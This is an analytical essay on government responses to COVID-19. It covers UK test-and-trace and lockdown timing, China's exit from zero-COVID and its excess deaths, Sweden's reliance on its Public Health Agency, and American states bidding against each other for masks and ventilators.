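In April 2020 the government hired two outsourcing companies, Serco and Sitel, to build a national contact-tracing service from scratch. Local public health teams already traced contacts for diseases such as tuberculosis, but the health policy professor Chris Ham writes in *The response to the Covid-19 pandemic* that ministers seemed unaware of this expertise. Councils received no detailed information about who had tested positive in their areas until the end of June.

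The companies' staff often had little to do, and they reached a much smaller share of contacts than the local teams did. Part of that gap arose because local teams handled outbreaks in places such as care homes, where a manager could list everyone involved.

Ministers had some reason to prefer a national contact-tracing service. They needed a lot of capacity quickly, and Ham thinks they worried that councils varied in quality and that the service people got would depend on where they lived. But a national service could also have passed cases to local teams from the start. The government began doing this in August 2020, after several councils had set up their own tracing.

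Councillor Bridget Smith (2026) writes in *Public health is a trusted partner* that local tracers used doorstep visits to reach people the national system had missed. Smith is not neutral, because she leads a group in the association that represents councils, but the Inquiry agrees that the government underused councils' expertise. England spent more than £25 billion on the whole test-and-trace programme. Councils also made mistakes. Ford (2026) reports in *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry* that the Inquiry found poor planning in local government contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on social care.

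The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) recommends a single system for the whole UK. ADPH (2026), the association of local public health directors, welcomes this as long as the government designs the system with councils and gives them data down to postcode level. So even the officials whom the national service bypassed do not want each area to build its own system. They are asking for something closer to South Korea's testing system, with national standards and many providers.

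### The March 2020 lockdown and the 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry finds that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that the UK had several times more cases than officials had estimated and that its hospitals might not cope. On 16 March the government asked people to keep their distance and to isolate if someone in their household was ill. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

Government scientists had also hesitated. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that attempts to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but that the experts did not know how far it had spread. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment.

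The Inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It adds that if the voluntary measures had started sooner, the country might have needed a shorter lockdown or none.

The 23,000 figure comes from 2021 modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The team divided the population of seven English regions by age and stage of infection, and fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital patients and test results. When they ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier, first-wave deaths in the model fell by 48%, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

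A rough calculation gives a larger effect than the Imperial estimate. In *We are learning the wrong lessons from lockdown*, Christina Pagel notes that hospital admissions in England had been doubling every four days. At that rate, infections would have more than tripled in a week, so locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 70% of the deaths. The Imperial estimate is probably lower because people had already begun to keep apart before 23 March.

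Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, long-standing critics of lockdowns, argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They have a point about the wording, since the Inquiry's summary states that modelling "shows" the 23,000 figure and gives no margin of error.

The statistician Simon Wood objects that the Imperial model implies that only full lockdowns made infections fall. His analysis of death records suggests that infections in the UK were already falling before 23 March, and that they began to fall only a day or two later in Sweden, which had no lockdown. Researchers who fitted alternative models to the same kind of data found little or no benefit from lockdowns. If Wood is right, an earlier lockdown would have saved far fewer than 23,000 people. But voluntary measures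 must then have worked well, and starting them a week earlier would have saved many lives. Either way, the government acted too late, although how many deaths the delay caused is uncertain.

The figure also measures the harm caused by the delay, not how much ministers were to blame for it. Ferguson said in Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll* that an earlier estimate of his had "the benefit of hindsight". Officials could see in mid-March that infections were growing exponentially, but they could not tell how many people already had the virus.

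### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The devolved governments could have acted before the UK government in early 2020, but the Inquiry finds that they relied on it too much. All four locked down on the same day.

The UK nations diverged more from the summer of 2020. England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July against scientific advice, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland eased theirs more gradually. The government had begun relaxing the lockdown in May on a single timetable for all of England, although infections had fallen further in London and the south than in the north. Ham thinks regional leaders could have prevented some of the resurgence that followed.

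In the autumn, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures. Cases grew more slowly there, and it avoided a national lockdown until January. Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not begin a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Advisers in Northern Ireland wanted a six-week shutdown, but its divided ministers agreed on only four weeks. The Inquiry judges that the Welsh and Northern Irish measures both came too late and were too short or weak.

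Devolution therefore helped in Scotland that autumn, but not reliably elsewhere. Scotland was also earlier than the other nations in advising care homes to isolate new arrivals from hospital, as the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) notes in a summary of the Inquiry's report on social care. Yet nearly half of Scotland's first-wave COVID-19 deaths were among care home residents. Different rules in each nation also confused the public and made enforcement harder.

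Money limited what the devolved governments could do. In October 2020 Wales asked the UK Treasury to bring forward a wage subsidy to cover its firebreak lockdown, and the Treasury refused. At the end of that month, when England was about to lock down, the Treasury extended its more generous furlough scheme across the UK.

### China after Omicron

Once China's leaders acknowledged the danger in January 2020, central command worked well. The government sent more than 40,000 health workers to Wuhan and the surrounding province, and Wuhan reopened in April. Under the zero-COVID policy, officials then tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. China reported only about 5,200 COVID-19 deaths before December 2022.

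Omicron spread so quickly that Chinese officials needed larger and longer lockdowns to stop it. In spring 2022, they confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. In May, the WHO's head, Tedros, said the zero-COVID policy was no longer sustainable. Chinese censors removed his remark from social media.

Hong Kong had already shown the danger of letting Omicron in before older people were vaccinated. More than 9,000 people died there in a few months in early 2022, most of them older people who had not completed their vaccinations. Mainland China had also left many older people without full vaccination. It had vaccinated working-age adults first, and in late November 2022 only about 66% of people over 80 had completed the initial course and 40% had received a booster. Zero-COVID probably made this worse, because older people who had little chance of catching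 the virus saw less reason to get vaccinated, and local officials put their staff and money into testing.

Researchers warned that ending zero-COVID would probably cause many deaths. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* lists three forecasts, which ranged from about 1 million to 2.1 million deaths. China's leaders could have used these forecasts to justify keeping the policy until they had vaccinated more people. Instead they kept it for months without a determined campaign to protect the oldest, then ended it at the start of winter.

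The Chinese government eased the rules slightly on 11 November and dropped most of them on 7 December. In between, an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them. Protests followed in several large cities. The economy was also suffering, and daily cases had reached a record despite the restrictions. Nobody outside the leadership knows which of these mattered most. The virus may have been escaping control anyway, in which case the leaders were partly accepting that the restrictions had already failed.

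### How many people died in China's reopening?

Chinese officials reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals between 9 December 2022 and 30 January 2023, a count that excludes deaths elsewhere. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*, a review of seven studies, found national estimates ranging from about 713,000 to 1.87 million excess deaths.

The lowest estimate comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used online searches for mourning and funeral terms to estimate deaths. By the same method, zero-COVID had saved about 1.48 million lives by November 2022, which still left a net gain of 767,000 lives. According to the study, its figures may be imprecise. Restrictions on funerals could also have reduced these searches, which would make the policy look better than it was.

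The highest estimate relies on obituaries from three universities, two in Beijing and one in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang. The researchers measured the rise in deaths there and used search data to estimate the rise among people aged 30 and over in the rest of the country. This extension is uncertain because retired university staff are not typical of China's population. In a separate study, *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.41 million deaths.

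Local death registers provide firmer evidence, but only for very small areas. In one Shanghai town of 66,703 people, 317 died in two months, when about 125 deaths would have been normal. The same increase across China would mean more than 2.5 million excess deaths, but one town is not enough to establish a national figure. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites a higher figure of over four million by the end of 2022. That calculation used the 2015–2019 average as its baseline, so it also included deaths that an ageing population would have had anyway.

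The review's range equals 0.5 to 1.3 deaths per thousand people in about two or three months. The United States reported 1.06 per thousand in all of 2020.

### How long did the mistakes last?

The table dates the contrary evidence to the first clear public or official warning. An earlier or later starting point would change the delays, but not their order of magnitude.

| Mistake | Contrary evidence | Policy change | Delay | What forced the change |
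|---|---|---|---|---|
| England: no lockdown | 13 March 2020, higher case estimates | 23 March 2020 | 10 days | Fear that hospitals would collapse |
| England: no community testing or tracing | 16 March 2020, WHO call to test every suspected case | 28 May 2020 | 10 weeks | The need for a way out of lockdown |
| England: tracing without councils | June 2020, first performance figures | 10 August 2020 | About 2 months | Poor results and councils acting alone |
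| England: weak autumn restrictions | 21 September 2020, SAGE advice for a short lockdown | 5 November 2020 | 45 days | Rising hospital admissions |
| China: zero-COVID with no safe exit | March 2022, deaths in Hong Kong | 7 December 2022 | About 9 months | Protests, economic losses and spreading infections |

The British and Chinese governments were both highly centralized, so centralization alone cannot explain why China took so much longer to change course. A likelier reason is that Britain was more open. Its government published weekly tracing figures that newspapers and councils could use against it, while China's censors suppressed criticism of zero-COVID. Even so, the British government usually changed course when hospitals were filling up, rather than when the evidence first supported a change.

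Defenders of central control can reply that governments with divided authority also persisted in mistakes. Switzerland's cantons had regained their powers by autumn 2020, and many were slow to tighten restrictions as infections rose sharply. In the UK, all four governments failed to act on the more contagious Alpha variant until infection levels were critical, although the Inquiry calls the threat "entirely foreseeable". Having separate governments protects against mistakes only if at least one of them judges the danger differently and the others notice.

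Martin, Kan and Fink compared the UK, Italy, Germany, Australia and Singapore in the first half of 2020 and found that countries with tested, trusting relations between central and local government generally did better. Their list includes two federations and a city-state, so such relations do not seem to require a particular type of constitution.

Central governments can also move fast once they decide. The UK was the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine and begin a vaccination campaign, in December 2020. China ended most of its restrictions for 1.4 billion people in a day. A federation would have struggled to do that, but the speed left hospitals and families no time to prepare. New Zealand, another unitary state that had kept the virus out, announced in October 2021 that it would phase out its elimination policy. When it began to reopen its borders in early 2022, more than 90% of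 people aged 12 and over had received two vaccine doses.

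## Why did Sweden leave its response to an expert agency?

Sweden's ministers left the response to the Public Health Agency mainly because they thought its advice was right. The constitution made strict measures slower to introduce but did not forbid them, and the ministers acted quickly without the agency when they chose to. Sweden had far more deaths than its Nordic neighbours in 2020, but its excess mortality (deaths above the expected number) over 2020 to 2022 as a whole was among the lowest in Europe.

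### What the constitution allowed

Sweden is a unitary state. Under *The Instrument of Government* (2024), its main constitutional law, the government runs the country and answers to the Riksdag, the parliament. But agencies do most of the administrative work, and Wenander notes in *Administrative Constitutional Review in Sweden* that they are separate from the government and its ministries, unlike agencies in most of Europe. Chapter 12 of the constitution bars ministers, and even the Riksdag, from telling an agency how to decide an individual case. A health minister could not tell an agency how to treat a particular restaurant, but the government could give agencies new tasks and issue its own national rules.

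Sweden also had no legal provision for a peacetime state of emergency in 2020. It relied on written law, whereas Norway and Denmark recognize an unwritten principle that lets a government exceed its normal powers in an extreme crisis. The Swedish constitution protects freedom of movement, so a general order to stay at home would have needed an act of the Riksdag. The constitution explicitly allows limits on public gatherings during an epidemic, and such limits were among the first binding rules. The Communicable Diseases Act dealt mostly with individual patients. To isolate someone against their will, a medical officer had to apply to a court and find a place in a health care facility, which was hardly practical with thousands of cases.

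These rules do not explain the whole delay, because the Riksdag can legislate quickly. The Swedish government's 2025 bill on crisis powers, *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap*, describes a law passed during the pandemic that took effect three days after a committee proposed it, not counting the time spent drafting it. The bill estimates that an urgent law can be ready in one or two weeks if a committee proposes it, or in about a month if the government does.

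In April 2020 the Riksdag gave the government temporary powers to close businesses and other venues. The government found the law difficult to use and never used it before it expired at the end of June. Officials started work on a replacement in August, and the new pandemic act came into force only in January 2021. The Coronavirus Commission (2022), an official inquiry led by the former judge Mats Melin, concluded that the government could have overcome the obstacles to clear leadership.

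The government's economic policy supports that conclusion. On 11 March 2020, one day after the agency raised its assessment of the risk of community transmission to very high, the government announced an emergency budget. It set aside more than 300 billion kronor for the pandemic that year and used only half. Spending money is legally easier than closing restaurants, but in late autumn, without a request from the agency, the government also limited public gatherings to eight people and restricted alcohol sales in restaurants.

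The Commission assumed that ministers had held back in the spring because they considered the agency's proposals the best for the country. It could not fully reconstruct their reasoning, partly because the government's offices were at first reluctant to share documents.

### The agency's strategy and the neighbours' restrictions

Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, led the agency's work on the virus and became its public face, although its director-general, Johan Carlson, was formally responsible. They relied mainly on advice that people were expected to follow voluntarily and wanted measures that the public would accept for a long time. Preschools and schools for children up to about 16 stayed open, while older students studied from home. The government limited public gatherings to 500 people on 12 March but did not lower the limit to 50 until 29 March. It banned visits to care homes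 from 1 April.

Many people changed their behaviour before anyone asked them to. Mobile phone data show that movement fell rapidly in March, before the agency advised people to work from home. Some of the agency's advice was vague, such as keeping "a sensible distance" in restaurants and, before Easter, thinking about whether a trip was necessary.

Denmark and Norway introduced much stricter measures on 11 and 12 March, and Finland's government declared emergency conditions a few days later, according to the Coronavirus Commission's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021). All three countries had respected health agencies. Danish ministers closed the border on 14 March, although their health agency had not recommended it. In Norway, an agency called the Directorate of Health formally ordered the closures, which went further than the country's public health institute had advised. So leaving a decision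 to experts does not necessarily produce a lenient policy, because experts in similar countries read the same evidence differently.

Sweden's restrictions were less strict than its neighbours' in March and April, but their average strictness from March to June was similar to that in Norway and Finland. This comparison, cited in *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024), is based on an Oxford University database that scores government restrictions. Sweden may also have started with more infections. Stockholm's schools had their winter holiday in the last week of February, when many families went skiing in Italy and Austria. Across Europe, regions with a holiday that week had appreciably higher excess mortality in the spring.

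### Testing and care homes

The Public Health Agency gave national advice, but Sweden's 21 regions ran hospitals and disease control, and its 290 municipalities ran care for older people. This division caused a coordination failure in testing. The government asked the agency for a testing strategy on 30 March and received one on 17 April. In it, the agency said that regional health services should not have to handle testing for key workers such as police officers. The regions then argued with the national government about who should test these workers and who should pay.

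The government had promised on 11 March to cover the regions' extra health care costs, and the Riksdag had added a billion kronor for testing, but the regions wanted the promise in writing. They reached an agreement with the government on 11 June. Sweden met its April target of 100,000 tests a week only in early September, long after the first wave. The Commission thought the law clearly made the regions responsible for testing anyone who might be infected, and it called the dispute a "complete failure".

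Care homes suffered most from the early spread. About 90% of the people who died in the spring of 2020 were 70 or older, and half of these lived in nursing homes. The inquiry's first report, from December 2020, found that Sweden had failed to protect the elderly, according to The Local's *What's the coronavirus commission?* Staff shortages and poor cooperation between municipal carers and regional doctors predated the pandemic. Two national agencies also gave care homes conflicting guidance on protective equipment because they could not agree on when staff needed it.

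By October 2021, 7.0 nursing home residents had died of COVID-19 for every 100 beds in Sweden, compared with 2.4 in Denmark and 0.7 in Norway and Finland. But nursing home residents made up a similar share of all COVID-19 deaths in Sweden (38%) and Denmark (37%). If poor care homes had been Sweden's main problem, its share should have been much higher. More likely, the virus was more widespread in the whole population and staff carried it into the homes, as the Commission also concluded. The agency had hoped to protect older people while the virus spread among others, but it had no workable plan for doing so.

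### Two ways of counting the dead

Sweden's results look very different depending on the measure. The table combines early confirmed deaths from *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland*, later confirmed deaths from Burström and colleagues, and excess deaths from *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024).

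| Deaths per 100,000 people | Sweden | Denmark | Norway | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed COVID-19 deaths to 5 July 2020 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Confirmed COVID-19 deaths to the end of 2023 | 257 | 162 | 106 | 206 |
| Excess deaths, 2020 | 75 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Excess deaths, 2021 | 17 | 33 | 27 | 45 |
| Excess deaths, 2022 | 25 | 52 | 88 | 130 |
| Excess deaths, 2020–2022 | 117 | 86 | 121 | 190 |

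Sweden did worst on confirmed deaths, both early on and in total, but its excess deaths over three years were level with Norway's and far below Finland's. One reason for the difference is that many of those who died in 2020 were already frail. Suppose the virus kills 100 people in 2020, 40 of whom would otherwise have died in 2021 or 2022. COVID-19 deaths rise by 100, but excess deaths over the three years rise by only 60. Confirmed deaths can also include people who had the virus but died of something else.

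*Cause-specific excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden* found that respiratory diseases other than COVID-19 also killed fewer people than expected in all four countries, with the largest reductions in Sweden and Norway. This helps explain why Sweden had many COVID-19 deaths in 2021 but few excess deaths. In the other three countries, most of the excess deaths came after Delta and Omicron had spread and governments had lifted their restrictions in early 2022.

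### How the baseline changes the ranking

The simplest estimate of expected deaths is the average from 2015 to 2019. It ignores the growing number of old people, which raises expected deaths, and improving health, which lowers them. In Sweden these two trends nearly cancelled out. In Denmark, official population projections made before the pandemic implied about 1,200 more deaths a year than the average did, so using the average made Denmark's excess deaths look larger.

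Forthun and colleagues instead extended the 2010–2019 trend in death rates and adjusted all four countries to the same age and sex structure. Because death rates had been falling, they expected fewer deaths each year, which raised Sweden's excess. When they used only 2015–2019 as the reference period, they expected more deaths and found a lower excess in all four countries. The table shows the effect of each method. Its last row is calculated from the rates that Forthun and colleagues report.

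| Baseline | Sweden | Denmark | Norway | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths, 2015–2019 | 4.4% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Population projections | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Trend of 2010–2019, same age and sex structure | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Sweden had the lowest excess mortality on the first two baselines, Denmark had the lowest on the third, and Finland had the highest on all three. The order of Sweden, Denmark and Norway could be due to chance, since the likely range for Sweden alone runs from 6 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected to 240 more. The gap between Sweden and the others in 2020 is much more certain, because Sweden had by far the highest excess mortality that year on every baseline.

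Some defenders of Sweden's approach argue that unusually few people died there in 2019, leaving more frail people alive when the virus arrived. Burström and colleagues cite a comparison with Denmark in which this effect explained only a small part of Sweden's excess deaths, and policy seemed to matter more.

A three-year total also doesn't show when people died. *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* compares Sweden with Norway, using the average of 2017–2019 as its baseline. About 60% of Sweden's excess deaths occurred in 2020, while 80% of Norway's occurred in 2022. If Sweden's excess deaths had followed Norway's timing, about 7,000 people who died in 2020 would have died later, and many would have had time to be vaccinated. Early restrictions therefore gave people in the neighbouring countries more time, but they did not guarantee a low three-year total, as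 Finland's result shows.

### What the Commission concluded

The Commission considered voluntary measures "fundamentally correct" and approved of keeping schools open for younger children. But it thought the early measures should have been much stricter. It said that returning holidaymakers should have stayed at home for at least seven days, and that in mid-March the government should have temporarily closed indoor places such as restaurants, shopping centres and swimming pools.

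It was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary, partly because many countries that used them had done worse than Sweden. That is weak evidence, because governments tend to impose lockdowns when an outbreak is already severe. Its other reasons were the loss of freedom and the risk that people would stop cooperating, which do not depend on the death figures.

Its main criticism was that the government had relied too much on a single source of advice. The agency's director-general had the final say on its judgements, and the agency appointed an outside advisory group only on 17 April, after settling on its approach. In July, ministers accepted three scenarios for the whole year ahead and did not ask for regular updates until late November. On 8 October they learned that the situation could become worse than the agency's worst case, but they did not immediately add restrictions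 of their own.

Almost all of Sweden's hundreds of regional and local bodies depended on one agency's view of the virus, and this dependence also slowed the correction of mistakes. In the spring of 2020, international experts recommended tracing the people a patient had met in the 48 hours before falling ill, but the agency kept to 24 hours until late February 2021. It also resisted advising masks on public transport in the first wave, then later recommended them without citing new evidence.

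The Commission recommended a new central body that could give other agencies binding orders in a crisis, and it wanted more than one agency to advise the government. It also proposed a duty to act early when the evidence is uncertain. The Communicable Diseases Act required measures to be based on science and proven experience, which nobody had for a new virus.

### Crisis powers after the 2026 election

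Sweden has amended its constitution to give the government emergency powers in peacetime. A constitutional amendment needs two votes in the Riksdag with an election between them. The Riksdag first approved this one on 3 December 2025 and adopted it on 11 November 2026, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026). Teige's *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?* (2026) reports a vote of 322 to 21. The changes take effect on 1 January 2027.

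Three-quarters of the members voting in the Riksdag will be able to activate the powers in a serious crisis. If the government clearly cannot wait for a vote, it can activate them itself, but must then seek the same majority as soon as possible. The government will be able to issue rules that normally require a law, and can do so without the Riksdag's prior authorization if delay would cause serious harm. Under the government's bill, rules issued without that authorization can last at most three months. They lapse sooner if the government does not submit them to the Riksdag within a week, or if the Riksdag rejects them or fails to consider them within a month. The Riksdag can withdraw the powers at any time.

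The Green Party opposed part of the reform. Riise objected in *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:155 Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* that the government could restrict people's rights before the Riksdag had agreed, and warned that some European governments had used crises as an excuse to do so.

With these powers, Swedish ministers could have closed restaurants within days in March 2020 instead of waiting weeks for a new law, but they were not asking for such a law at the time. The amendments also leave agencies' independence and regions' self-government unchanged, so a future government could still follow a single agency's advice for too long.

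## Why did American states bid against each other for medical supplies?

American states bid against each other in the spring of 2020 because the national stockpile was nearly empty and the federal government left most of the buying to them. Masks and ventilators would have been scarce anyway because every country wanted them at once. But federal officials had the legal power to buy for the whole country and decide who got supplies first, and they made little use of it until late March.

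### The Strategic National Stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile, run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is a federal store of drugs and equipment for topping up state and local supplies in an emergency. In January 2020 it held about 12.5 million N95 masks, which filter at least 95% of airborne particles, and many were past their expiry date. The country would need an estimated 350 million a month, according to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The stockpile therefore held about one day's supply.

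Officials had stocked the Strategic National Stockpile mainly for terrorist attacks and influenza. They gave priority to products that nobody sells commercially and bought fewer masks, which hospitals could normally get from ordinary suppliers. Hospitals also kept little stock and relied on frequent deliveries. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) describes an August 2019 government exercise in which participants concluded that in a pandemic, factories could not meet demand and countries would keep supplies for their own citizens.

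HHS sent out most of its masks in March 2020, dividing them by population rather than need. New Jersey, which had a severe outbreak, received less than 5% of the N95 masks it asked for, while Wyoming received more than ten times its request. North Dakota got 73,000 without asking for any. Louisiana received about 382,000 more surgical masks than it wanted, enough to cover New Jersey's shortfall of about 375,000. An HHS plan from 11 March would have reserved a quarter of the supplies for places with intense transmission. HHS could not tell the Senate investigators why it had not followed this plan.

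Robert Kadlec, the official responsible for the stockpile, told investigators he had no money for mask contracts before 5 March. HHS signed its first large contracts on 21 March, for 598 million N95 masks. Deliveries began in May, and less than 2% of the order arrived that month.

### Fifty states, thousands of hospitals and a federal buyer

On 19 March President Trump said that the federal government was "not a shipping clerk" and was not supposed to buy and ship vast amounts of supplies, according to a memo by the Democratic chair of the House oversight committee (Maloney 2020, *Information Provided by Medical Distribution Companies*). The same day, he put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of the federal response. FEMA followed its usual approach to disasters. *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (DHS Office of Inspector General 2021) summarizes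 that approach as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". It suits a hurricane, when a few states need help and the rest have supplies to spare, but in March 2020 every state wanted the same goods.

States also had to compete with federal agencies for supplies. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared the bidding to "being on eBay with 50 other States". Officials in Illinois thought they had secured 1.5 million N95 masks, then learned that they would lose the first shipment unless they paid within 24 hours. One of them drove from the state capital with a cheque for $3.5 million to meet the broker in a McDonald's car park.

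Hospitals also bid for supplies. Inspectors interviewed managers at 323 hospitals between 23 and 27 March for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Many managers said they were competing with other hospitals and wanted national coordination. One hospital's mask use had risen from about 200 a day to 2,000. Another reported that the price of a mask had risen from 50 cents to $6, according to WITF (2020), and a third had received masks from the federal government that had expired ten years earlier.

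Competition also made demand look larger than it was. Hospitals that could get only their usual quantities from their regular distributors also placed large orders elsewhere. FEMA's system for handling requests listed 384 of its 4,280 entries more than once. Neither sellers nor officials could tell how much the country needed.

Governors of both parties complained that federal agencies had taken supplies their states had ordered. Charlie Baker of Massachusetts said that federal authorities had impounded three million masks at the Port of New York. He then used the New England Patriots football team's plane to bring about a million from China. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, said that FEMA had taken over an order for 500 ventilators, and Trump later announced that the state would get 100. FEMA denied seizing shipments. When an order disappeared, the state often could not tell whether an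 agency had taken the goods or the seller had found a higher bidder.

Urgency also attracted dishonest and unreliable sellers. New York State paid $69 million to an engineer with no experience in medical supplies for 1,450 ventilators, none of which arrived. Federal agencies made similar mistakes. According to ProPublica, the Department of Veterans Affairs awarded a $34.5 million contract to a seller who later pleaded guilty to fraud, and FEMA paid millions of dollars for unusable test tubes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that agencies had awarded less than half of their COVID-19 contract money through competition by June (GAO (2020)).

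### What bidding does to prices and supply

Suppose several states want ventilators and only 1,000 exist. If bidding raises the price of each one from $25,000 to $45,000, a rise that Cuomo described, the states spend $20 million more in total without getting any more machines. The ventilators go to the richest or quickest buyers rather than the neediest.

If the sellers are American, the extra $20 million is not lost to the country, but states have less to spend on nurses or tests. Poor distribution of supplies may do more harm than the extra spending. If a rich state keeps 300 ventilators in storage while a poorer one is 300 short, people may die even though the country has enough machines.

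Now suppose the higher price leads factories to make another 500 ventilators. The states pay 1,500 × $45,000 = $67.5 million, which is $42.5 million more than they would have paid for 1,000 at the old price. Each extra machine effectively costs them $85,000, because the higher price also applies to the 1,000 the factories would have made anyway.

A single buyer might save money by paying $25,000 for each of the first 1,000 machines and $45,000 for each of the other 500. The total would be $47.5 million, which is $20 million less than paying $45,000 for all 1,500. But this would work only if the buyer knew the factories' costs and the factories had nowhere else to sell. In 2020 they could sell to other countries, so even a single buyer for the whole United States could not have set its own price.

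Higher prices increase production when manufacturers have spare capacity and materials and expect the demand to last. Mike Bowen, who ran the mask maker Prestige Ameritech, asked federal officials on 11 March for help restarting idle production lines. He warned that a rush of short-term government orders would drive away his regular hospital customers and eventually put him out of business. In May he turned down a federal contract because it was too short. Materials were also scarce. The distributor Medline told Maloney's staff that enough fabric for its gowns was "unavailable at any price".

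In late March 2020, Germany's federal health ministry guaranteed any supplier €4.50 for each high-filtration mask delivered by the end of April. The offer attracted far more masks than the ministry had planned for. The ministry eventually bought about 5.8 billion masks of all kinds for €5.9 billion, and federal auditors found that more than half were destroyed or due for destruction without being used. Some of these masks would otherwise have gone to other countries, so world production did not necessarily rise by as much as Germany's deliveries.

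### Project Airbridge

On 28 March the American distributors' trade association asked FEMA to decide which places should get supplies first, because private companies were "not in a position to make these judgments". The next day the federal government launched Project Airbridge, which paid to fly protective equipment from Asia to American distributors. Flights took about four days, compared with 36 by sea. The distributors still owned the goods and set the prices. They agreed to sell at least half of each cargo in areas that federal officials chose, but could sell the rest anywhere.

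FEMA spent $237.6 million to transport about 1.1 billion items, according to HSToday's summary of an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That is about 22 cents an item, and most of the items were gloves. By 18 June, FEMA had counted 937 million gloves but only about 1.5 million N95 masks, enough to meet the estimated national need for about three hours.

The auditors could confirm that only 35% of the equipment had reached health care facilities in the priority areas. They concluded that the project "appears to have had little impact" on the worst shortages, as Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023) reports. FEMA replied that the shortages had been real. The auditors did not dispute that but found that the flights had mainly added to distributors' already large stocks. Faster transport also did not stop states and hospitals from bidding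 for the goods once they had landed.

### Loans, joint buying and the Defense Production Act

States could share ventilators because their outbreaks peaked at different times. In early April Oregon sent 140 to New York, and California lent 500 to the national stockpile for other states to use. Later that month New York sent some of its own to Michigan, Maryland and New Jersey. New York had asked for about 30,000 ventilators but needed far fewer.

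Federal officials argued that states had overestimated their needs, according to Fierce Healthcare. They were largely right about ventilators, but governors had good reason to ask for too many. If a state ordered too few, its own residents would die, while most of the harm from ordering too many would fall on patients elsewhere. Lending ventilators between states reduces this problem only if the lending state trusts that it will get them back before its own outbreak peaks.

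On 3 May seven northeastern states, including New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, agreed to buy equipment together. They had been spending about $5 billion a year between them, so they could bargain as one large customer. But the region's worst weeks had already passed, and the group still had to compete with FEMA and the other 43 states.

The federal government had a stronger tool, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows agencies to put their orders ahead of other customers' and to pay companies to expand production. Priority orders alone don't increase the supply of masks, and they may make a hospital that ordered earlier wait longer. Paying for new production lines increases supply but takes months.

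GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) counts 43 contracts, initially worth about $3.9 billion, that used the act's powers or similar ones between March and September 2020. By September, companies had delivered 166.5 million N95-type masks and nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators ordered. The stockpile then had all the ventilators it needed, and the government sent thousands abroad, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US spent $200M to send thousands of ventilators to other countries*. National purchasing worked, but the supplies came too late for the spring peak.

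The federal agency that buys supplies for the armed forces, the Defense Logistics Agency, was quicker. From 26 March it used existing contracts to order 8,000 ventilators before any customer had asked for them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that only one of the agency's 16 customers had significant delays, and that customer had changed its order.

A national buyer does not always get the best price. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS overpaid $500M for ventilators, House oversight panel says* reports that HHS agreed to pay Philips $15,000 each for 42,900 ventilators, although other American buyers had paid as little as $9,327. House Democrats put the overpayment at up to $500 million, which assumes that Philips would have accepted the $3,280 price in a 2014 contract. Compared with the lowest price other buyers paid, the overpayment would be about $243 million. The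 White House called the Democrats' report a stunt. HHS cancelled most of the order in August, so the actual loss was smaller. Philips had offered on 21 January to speed up deliveries, but HHS did not accept.

### Export bans and joint vaccine purchase in the European Union

European governments also competed for supplies. On 4 March 2020 Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to other members of the European Union. France requisitioned masks, including millions that a Swedish company had stored in Lyon, many of them for customers in Italy and Spain. Italy had asked its partners for masks in late February, and at first none responded.

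National governments in the EU run their own health care, but the EU sets trade policy. On 15 March the European Commission, the EU's executive, required exporters to get permission before selling protective equipment outside the EU. Germany and France then relaxed their restrictions on sales to other members. These changes reopened trade within the EU but shifted part of the shortage to countries outside it.

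In June 2020 the EU member states agreed that the European Commission would negotiate vaccine purchases for all 27. They promised not to hold separate talks with the same companies, and each was entitled to a share of the doses based on its population. Smaller and poorer countries gained the most, since Germany could easily have outbid Malta or Bulgaria.

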